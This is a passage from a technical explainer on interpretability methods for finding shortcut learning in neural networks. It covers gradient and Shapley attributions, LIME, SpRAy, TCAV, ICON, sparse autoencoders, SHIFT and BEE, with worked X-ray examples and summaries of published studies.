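where f(x) is the model's score for one class and xⱼ is the value of pixel j. It answers the question of how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A network can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. The user chooses which class to explain, whether to use the raw score or the probability, and whether to keep the signs. There is no baseline to choose.

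The gradient measures only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose a network adds 3 to its score once a tag in the corner of an X-ray reaches a certain darkness, and further darkening has no effect. If the tag is much darker than that, the gradient for the tag is zero, even though erasing the tag would lower the score by 3.

Grad-CAM, a popular variant for image networks, works with the last layer that still has a spatial layout. It computes

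map = max(0, Σₖ ωₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the activity of channel k across the image and ωₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that activity. Because the formula sets negative values to zero, the map cannot show a feature that counted against the class.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method follows a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

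attributionⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

In practice, software averages the gradient at a few dozen points on the line and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the dark tag example, the tag is faint at the early points and the gradient there is nonzero, so the method recovers the full 3. The method divides the gap between this score and the baseline's score among the pixels. The user has to choose the baseline, which is often a black image.

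Shapley values divide the same gap in another way, borrowed from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the expected score when the features in the set S have this input's values and the rest take values from the baseline data. With p features, the attribution is

attributionⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

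This is the same as revealing the features one at a time in random order, recording how much the expected score changes when feature j appears, and averaging over all orders. If the score were 4 × sign × tag and a patient had both, with an all-zero baseline, the first feature revealed would add nothing and the second would add 4, so each feature gets 2 on average over the two orders. The number of sets of features doubles with every extra feature, so for large inputs software has to sample them or use shortcuts.

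The user chooses the baseline data and how to fill in the features that are still hidden. The user can draw their values independently of the revealed features (independent filling) or draw values that are plausible given the revealed features (conditional filling). Conditional filling can credit a feature that the model never reads. Suppose a model's score is 3 × tag and a patient has the sign of disease but no tag. In the training data of the earlier X-ray example, half of all patients have a tag, but 86% of patients with the sign do. Independent filling gives the sign 0 and the tag −1.5. Conditional filling gives the sign +0.54 and the tag −2.04, because revealing the sign makes a tag more likely. Someone checking what a model relies on should therefore use independent filling, even though it creates some unrealistic patients.

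### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the ability to run the model. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model g that predicts the output from which patches remain. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with at most K nonzero weights in g

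where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches it kept, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. The weights of g are the attributions. They answer the question of which simple rule best imitates the model on partly erased versions of this input.

LIME requires the user to choose more than the other methods do: the pieces, what replaces a missing piece, the distance D, the width σ, the limit K and the number of copies. For text, the pieces are words. The choice of pieces limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches could explain that prediction.

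### How the baseline can hide a tag

The X-ray classifier from the first section computes the score 2 × sign + 3 × tag − 2.5 and outputs "sick" if it is above zero. A sick patient from a ward that does not use tags has sign = 1 and tag = 0. The score is −0.5, so the classifier wrongly outputs "well". The table gives the attributions for this mistake.

| Method | Baseline | Sign | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
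| Gradient | none | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | both features 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | both features 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP | healthy patient with a tag | +2 | −3 |
| LIME | sign erased | +2 | no score |

The classifier missed the disease because the tag was absent. The average baseline shows this, since the largest attribution is the −1.5 for the tag. With the all-zero baseline, the sign of disease raised the score, as it should, and the tag appears to have played no part, so a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the sign was just too weak.

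All the rows describe the same classifier correctly. For a linear score, integrated gradients and SHAP both reduce to weight × (value − baseline value), so any feature at its baseline value gets zero, however large its weight. The seemingly neutral baseline of zeros means "no tag" here, and the patient has no tag, so the tag gets zero. LIME also misses the tag because it only removes things that are in the input and never adds a tag.

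The fault would show up on other patients, because a healthy patient with a tag gets +3 for the tag even with the all-zero baseline. A reviewer should therefore look at inputs with and without any suspected feature, and repeat the attribution with a baseline in which the feature has a different value. For a table of records, the average of the training data is a reasonable default baseline. For images, the average is a blur unlike anything the network has seen, so several real images of another class may work better.

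### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. To produce one, they trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight but misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

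Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. LIME then highlighted the patches behind each prediction, and these were mostly snow. After seeing them, 3 students trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

This is good evidence that a heat map can draw attention to a shortcut that people can see and name. But it was an easy case, since nearly half the students had thought of snow without help. The experiment also did not include a sound classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations make people distrust bad models specifically or models in general. A later section covers user studies with planted shortcuts that were harder to spot.

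The same paper also describes a spurious dependency that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters.

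### Searching thousands of maps for odd strategies

Delzer and Bender point out that a reviewer who looks at heat maps one by one may never reach an image that contains the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort many maps automatically, so that a person has to look at only a few of each kind.

Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share, or relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

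Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with relevance 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 2 and 1. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Wang and colleagues note that a common version of LRP multiplies each input value by its gradient, apart from a scaling factor. That version would give the missing tag 3 × 0 = 0, just as an all-zero baseline does.

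SpRAy then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute a heat map for every image that belongs to the class under study.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size, which makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to detail.
3. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps, for example by exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and keep only the links between near neighbours.
4. Treat the maps as points in a network with these links, and compute the eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix that have the smallest eigenvalues. These give each map a few coordinates that place well-connected maps close together. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.
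5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates and look at examples from each cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and found four clusters among the horse photographs. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted a source tag from a photographer's website, printed as a line of text at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers erased the tag from one of these photographs, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of the car.

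Researchers had used PASCAL VOC for years without noticing the tag. SpRAy revealed it without anyone having to suspect it first, which few other methods in this section can do. The edits were still needed to show that the classifier relied on the tag.

The method works best when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image and occurs often enough to form a cluster. It worked well in Delzer and Bender's example of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, where the maps split into one group for colour and another for shape. But in their wider comparison, SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with very unequal groups. In some of their training sets, only 8 of 800 images showed a given class with the "wrong" value of the shortcut.

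Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe some shortcuts in medical images that are easy to localise and others that are not. Photographs of harmless skin lesions often include a band-aid, which a network can learn to treat as a sign of a benign lesion. A heat map can outline the band-aid, but a slight shift in colour or brightness from a different scanner affects the whole image, so no region stands out. Other artefacts lie on top of the tissue that a doctor would examine. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering maps from deeper layers in such cases, since features that overlap in the image may occupy separate channels there.

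### Two networks that read diffraction patterns

Materials scientists also use attribution. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks in a paper published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. Both networks estimated the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a material scatters X-rays. One network had first learned from ordinary photographs, and the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

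Both networks were highly accurate in ordinary tests. Heat maps and robustness tests showed that the network trained on only 250 real examples, without simulated data, relied on background texture and pixel noise, whereas the other relied on the Bragg reflections, the peaks and rings that the crystal structure produces. The first network apparently had too little data to learn the physics, so it learned other patterns that still gave accurate predictions.

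Combining maps with robustness tests makes this more convincing than maps alone. A network's use of the background may still be justified, for instance if it subtracts the background from the signal. The later section on judging features discusses this complication.

*Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) averaged the absolute integrated gradients for each class of crystal and found that the resulting profiles grouped by crystal symmetry. It concludes that the model learned physically meaningful rules rather than quirks of the dataset. That may well be true, but integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, so with a flat baseline of zero, tall peaks tend to get high scores because they are tall. Since related crystals have peaks in similar places, their profiles could look alike for this reason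 too.

### Removing patches instead of painting over them

LIME and many related methods cover part of an image with grey, black or blur and record the change in output. The network may then respond to the covering itself, an error called missingness bias. In one demonstration, a standard network labelled a partly masked image of a corgi as a doormat and a masked image of a panda as a soccer ball.

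Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid the covering altogether. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, called tokens, and can process a list of them with some missing. For a common model with 196 tokens per image, Kang and colleagues remove one at a time and compute

δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class with all the tokens and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without token k. This difference is one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, with a weight of 1/196.

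They then compare the tokens inside a box that human annotators drew around the object with the tokens outside it:

M-TSI = (largest δ outside the box) / (largest δ inside the box)

A score above 1 on the first index means that something outside the box had more influence than anything inside it, so a program can flag suspicious images without anyone looking at the maps. A second index, A-TSI, uses averages instead of the largest values.

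Kang and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet photographs with three versions of one architecture that differed only in training. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the version trained on labels, 0.35 for one first trained without labels by a method called DINO, and 0.68 for one first trained without labels by another method, MAE. So models of the same design can differ considerably in how much they use the surroundings. On images that at least one model got wrong, the averages were higher, between 0.83 and 0.94. The method also picked out photographs in which a watermark was the most influential part. In a trial on mammograms, some high scores came from fat tissue outside the breast.

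A high score can have causes other than a shortcut. Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the three classes with the highest M-TSI among correctly classified images for all three models. Pictures labelled "space bar" look nearly identical to those labelled "typewriter keyboard", and the box covers only the bar. Object size also affects the score. If the box contains 10 tokens, the index compares the largest of the 186 values outside it with the largest of the 10 inside, and the larger group is more likely to contain an extreme value by chance. Consistent with this, the average for the model trained on labels fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest.

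Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known shortcuts. Removing single tokens can also miss a shortcut. If a hospital tag covers two tokens and the model can recognise it from either one, removing one changes nothing, and both get a score near zero.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The baseline problem is part of a more general difficulty. A user may want to infer from the attributions for one input how the model behaves near it, for example whether small changes to a watermark affect the predicted risk of disease. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, no way of interpreting the attributions alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

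The theorem applies to methods that are complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the attribution for a feature depends only on its own function. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away, as ordinary neural networks can. The baseline must extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image nearly always does.

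An example with one feature is enough to show why it holds. Let t be the darkness of a hospital tag, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.8 on this X-ray. The table shows four models whose scores change linearly between the listed points.

| Model | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly darker tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3 | none |
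| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | +3 | score rises |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +3 | score falls |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | score falls |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0, regardless of the scores at other values. The first three models have the same attribution but react differently to a darker tag. Model D has an attribution of zero but is as sensitive as model C. The argument extends to models with many features because linearity allows the other features to be added without changing this one's attribution.

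Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by its worst performance over all the models it has to tell apart. Someone who answers "sensitive" at random with probability q is right about sensitive models with probability q and about insensitive ones with probability 1 − q. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and they prove that no test based on these attributions can guarantee a higher total. The theorem concerns the worst case, so tests could still usually do better on trained networks. But the methods also failed in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

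Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistake in practice, a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that the values could not support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

Correlated features cause a separate problem when someone retrains the model, because equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same between models, and still place one of the two features above the other. This matters little to someone checking one finished model, but the ranking they find may not carry over to the next version.

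The theorem leaves several options. A plain gradient correctly gives the effect of very small changes to the input. For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between its value and the baseline gives the feature's weight, provided that the difference is not zero. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model enough times to answer it. To learn whether the X-ray classifier would change its diagnosis if the untagged patient had a tag, a reviewer needs two runs, one without the tag and one with it. Adding the tag raises the score from −0.5 to 2.5 and changes the diagnosis from "well" to "sick". To test the effect of the tag's darkness, the reviewer would choose a range of darkness, run the model at points across it and record the largest change.

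Attributions are still useful for choosing which feature to query directly, since direct queries don't help with that choice. With independent filling, a nonzero Shapley value means that the output depends on the feature for at least some combination of input and baseline values, and a nonzero integrated gradient means that it does somewhere on the path. A zero does not rule out that the model relies on the feature. To query a feature directly, the reviewer must also be able to change it alone, which is simple for a tag in the corner of an X-ray and much harder for the texture of a lung.

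## Finding readable features inside an opaque network

Attributions to parts of the input cannot express a property such as "this biography describes a woman", which depends on pronouns, names and other words scattered through the text. A network that relies on such a property must represent it in its internal activity, so other methods look for features there. Some require the user to choose a concept and then search for it. Others learn a large set of features from the activity, which are named afterwards.

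### Testing a concept that the user already suspects

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018, which measures how sensitive a trained network is to a concept that the user defines with examples. For example, a user could use it to check whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that doctors often lay beside a lesion.

1. The user collects pictures that contain rulers and a set of random pictures.
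2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activity a(x) at one chosen layer.
3. The user fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets by this activity. The vector v that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the ruler pictures is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of melanoma, the user computes

   sensitivity = ∇h(a(x)) · v

   where h turns the layer's activity into the melanoma score. A positive value means that a small step towards "ruler" would raise the score.
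5. The TCAV score is the fraction of melanoma pictures with a positive sensitivity.

Even a direction fitted to two sets of random pictures gets a score, so the user repeats the procedure with many random sets and drops concepts whose scores look no different from those of random directions. The score also ignores the size of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1.

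TCAV can test for concepts that no patch of an image could show, such as a sepia tone. But the user has to name the concept first and find examples of it. Users who haven't noticed the hospital tags on a set of X-rays won't collect tagged X-rays to test.

### Why a concept that can be decoded may not be used

The linear classifier in step 3 is a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed just because the concept correlates with something else the network encodes.

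In the earlier X-ray example, the sign of disease and the hospital tag agree for 86% of patients. If a classifier uses only the sign, a probe can still predict the tag from the classifier's activity with 86% accuracy. TCAV's gradient step does not fix this, because the direction that separates tagged from untagged X-rays is the direction of the sign. Moving along it raises the classifier's disease score for every patient, so TCAV gives the unused tag a perfect score of 1.

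Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, replace the question of whether a probe can predict a concept. They ask how much of the variance in a layer's activity each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the true outcome. Their method looks for a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of units that have the largest possible covariance,

max Cov(Hu, Cv), with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1

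where H holds the layer's activity for each input and C holds the concepts and the outcome. It removes that pair from the data and repeats. It then divides the variance of each pair among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones have not explained. ICON reports whatever is left over as an unexplained share.

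Rane and colleagues tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by inserting a picture of a microscope lens into some photographs. One classifier was trained without the lens, so it could not have learned to rely on the lens. They audited this classifier on datasets in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance of all concepts, while ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In classifiers trained with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma images, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose to 43%.

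The layers also showed the difference between encoding a feature and using it. The early layers of the clean classifier encoded the lens because it was in the pictures, but the later layers filtered it out. In a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, the lens kept a large share through to the output.

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe rated sex, body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself as important, so it was unclear whether the network had found a real sign of drinking. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on participants among whom sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but this finding fits ICON's result much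 better than the probe's.

On a network that predicts age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. Employment status is easy to predict from anything that tracks age, because older people are more often retired. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and almost none to these two concepts. A separate statistical test, which held age constant, found that the prediction depended on three of eight candidate concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

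ICON's rule for shared variance reduces false alarms but can also cause misses. The table shows ICON's shares for two versions of the X-ray classifier, with the tag as the only named concept besides the true diagnosis. The version that relies on the tag classifies every tagged patient as sick.

| Score | Tags in the auditing data | Probe's accuracy for the tag | Share of tag | Share of diagnosis | Unexplained |
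|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × sign − 1.5 | as in training | 86% | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 × sign − 1.5 | assigned by coin flip | 50% | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 × sign + 2 × tag − 1.5 | as in training | 93% | 3.5% | 81.5% | 15% |
| 3 × sign + 2 × tag − 1.5 | assigned by coin flip | 75% | 31% | 44% | 25% |

In the third row, the true diagnosis correlates with the score slightly more than the tag does, so it is credited with nearly all the variance they share. A reviewer who saw 3.5% for the tag would probably approve the classifier. When tags are assigned by coin flip, the tag's percentage rises to 31%. It therefore seems wise to audit on data in which the suspected shortcut and the outcome are unrelated, if such data exist.

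Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any concept that ICON picks out with a targeted test, because the method only observes the network without changing it. ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Like TCAV, it can score only the concepts on the user's list. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is missing something, but it doesn't show what is missing.

### Sparse autoencoders

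Researchers can rarely find features that nobody has listed by examining a network's neurons one by one, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and store them as overlapping directions. Any one input involves only a few of these concepts, and a sparse autoencoder uses this to separate the directions.

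A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the activity x at one place in the original network as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input x. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activity the features don't reproduce. The activity might be a list of 512 numbers, and the dictionary might hold 32,768 features, with perhaps a hundred active at once.

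In its basic form, the autoencoder computes each activation as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

and training chooses w, c, v and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the sum except the error. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity and pushes most activations to exactly zero, as the elastic net did with weights. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Nothing in this loss mentions meaning, so the training may or may not produce features that a person can name.

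Researchers label features after finding them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) labelled a feature by looking at the passages of text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they set it to zero. Volunteers also rated the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Features that mattered to a classifier of biographies averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons 36.0. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they often described a feature by its topic when it tracked grammar, such as plural nouns.

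A label of this kind is a hypothesis based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. It recommends testing whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, including text chosen to resemble the concept without containing it.

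The remaining step is to estimate how much each feature affects an output. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the negative log-probability of the correct label. The effect of setting feature i to zero is

effectᵢ = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

Computing this effect exactly takes one run of the network per feature. Marks and colleagues approximate it for all features at once as −fᵢ(x) × ∂m/∂fᵢ, a gradient attribution with a baseline of zero, applied to internal features instead of pixels. The approximation underestimated effects in early layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the feature's value and zero, as in integrated gradients. As with the missing tag, a feature inactive on an input gets an effect of zero, even if its absence caused the mistake.

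The error term also matters when someone edits a feature, because replacing the original activity with the edited reconstruction removes the error, which accounts for part of the change in output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back so that only the edited feature differs. The features that Marks and colleagues trained left 1% to 15% of the variance in the error, and a later section considers what that error may contain.

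### SHIFT, a shortcut removed by reading features

Marks and colleagues used these steps to remove a shortcut from a classifier, a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. Gender predicted the label perfectly in this training set, so the classifier could not learn from it that profession was the intended task.

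The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. SHIFT then has four steps.

1. Estimate the effect of every sparse autoencoder feature on the classifier's accuracy, and keep those above a threshold. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. Read each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They kept features such as one that responds to "nurse" and "RN".
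3. Ablate the irrelevant features, here by setting them to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the linear layer on the original data with those features still ablated.

The researchers tested the resulting classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

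| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck with 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
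| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A removal score expresses the gain as a fraction of the possible gain:

removal score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

For SHIFT this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and retraining raises it to 1.00. The same calculation on worst-group accuracy gives 0.76 before retraining and 0.96 after, so the average understates the remaining fault.

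The rows with gender labels show what the readable features contributed. The researchers tried to repeat SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced set to pick 55 neurons to ablate, the removal score was only 0.44. When they chose features in the same way, average accuracy equalled SHIFT's, but worst-group accuracy was lower than with the features that people had chosen by reading.

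Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, also had little success with neurons. They studied a skin-cancer classifier that treated coloured calibration patches as a sign of a benign lesion, and scored each neuron in the last layer by how much of its heat map fell on the patch. Some neurons responded to the patch alone, but others responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others. When the researchers disconnected the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%. The mixed neurons still carried information about the patch, and removing them would also have removed information about the lesion.

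SHIFT is good evidence that sparse autoencoder features can separate a shortcut from the intended signal well enough for a person to remove it, but weaker evidence that an inspector would discover an unknown shortcut. The researchers judged the 67 features themselves, and they had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. Gender is also one of the easiest shortcuts to recognise, since many of the features responded to pronouns and first names. A feature for a punctuation quirk that differed between two sources of biographies would have been easier to overlook.

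### Automating the test

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of features, which makes it slow to repeat. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model rated how strongly each feature related to gender and to profession, based on the five passages that activated the feature most and the words the feature promoted.

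The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement at best, and on two familiar concepts. The model tended to miss relationships that the researchers saw. Still, removal scores with and without the model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the version without it, which needs less computation, ranked autoencoders in much the same order.

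Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this automated version in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They trained a probe to predict the known shortcut, such as gender, and used it to pick the features to ablate, usually 20. They then computed the removal score for pairs of professions and for pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the shortcut was whether the review was positive. The score therefore measures whether a few features capture a shortcut for which labels already exist, and no longer involves a person reading the features and judging that one makes no sense.

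The benchmark can still help in choosing an autoencoder. Autoencoders that reconstructed the network's activity more accurately did not reliably get higher removal scores. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns general and specific features together in nested dictionaries, performed best, although its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of some other designs. For most other designs, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made individual features easier to interpret but lowered the removal score when the number of ablated features was held fixed.

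Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features, so 20 of them no longer cover it. A related fault, feature absorption, matters even more to a person reading labels. A feature for "starts with S" may be active on 95% of words that start with S but inactive on the rest, because more specific features activate on those words instead. So when a "hospital tag" feature is inactive, an inspector cannot conclude that the network has no information about the tag.

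Comparisons with simpler tools have been less favourable to sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks in the benchmark. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two 2025 studies that disagreed about classification. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers using autoencoder features did better than those using the network's ordinary activity at the last word of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder-based classifiers with stronger ones that combined the ordinary activity from the whole text, and much of the apparent advantage disappeared. The studies also differed in other ways, but the second shows how much the result depends on the quality of the baseline.

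For a shortcut that someone can already label, a plain probe takes fewer resources than a sparse autoencoder and is often at least as good. The stronger argument for sparse autoencoders is that they supply a list of features to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Benchmarks that start from a labelled shortcut do not measure this advantage. Scores also need to be compared with those of autoencoders trained on random networks, which the next section covers.

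### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

Reading every feature in a dictionary of 65,000 is impractical, so a search for unknown shortcuts needs a way to rank candidates. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2026) ranks them by how training changes a pretrained model. Its method, BEE, starts with a model such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog".

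BEE puts a linear layer on top of these embeddings. The weights for each class start as the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training then shifts them towards whatever helps predict the label. Afterwards, BEE searches for phrases whose embeddings lie close to the new weights.

1. A captioning model describes the training images, and a program extracts key phrases from the captions.
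2. A language model and a dictionary of word relations remove phrases that refer to one of the classes.
3. For each remaining phrase c and class k, BEE computes

   score = wₖ · M(c) − min over classes k′ of wₖ′ · M(c)

   where wₖ is the trained weight vector and M(c) is the embedding of the phrase. A high score means that the phrase is much closer to this class than to at least one other.
4. BEE sorts the phrases by score and keeps those above the point where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

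For the class "fire truck" in ImageNet, one of the phrases was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues tested it with 1,000 generated images of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl, and checked the images by hand. The model correctly labelled all the images without firemen, but only 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the images with firemen "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog cut accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and the model labelled 37.2% of the altered pictures "American lobster".

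Adding a second subject to a picture naturally lowers accuracy somewhat, because it competes with the first, but this alone would not explain why the wrong answer was so often the one BEE had predicted. The same pictures of firemen and peafowl also misled other ImageNet models. Accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1% for ResNet-50 and to 81.5% for Swin-B, a transformer. These models did not start from CLIP, so Păduraru and colleagues think the association comes mainly from ImageNet.

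BEE does not need training or test images that contradict the shortcut. To show this, the researchers removed all such images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. An ordinary classifier then reached 43.2% worst-group accuracy. Accuracy rose to 57.9% when they penalised a class's weights for being closer to some of BEE's phrases than other classes' weights were. With random phrases it was 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right phrases. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the gain was less than one percentage point.

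The researchers also applied BEE to the text of chest X-ray reports. It linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", probably because reports of healthy patients mention the examination while other reports mention the disease. Adding the phrase to every report lowered the detection rate for reports with a finding by 2.2%. The dependency is real but its average effect is small, even though the researchers wrote a sentence about a diseased chest that the classifier labelled "no finding".

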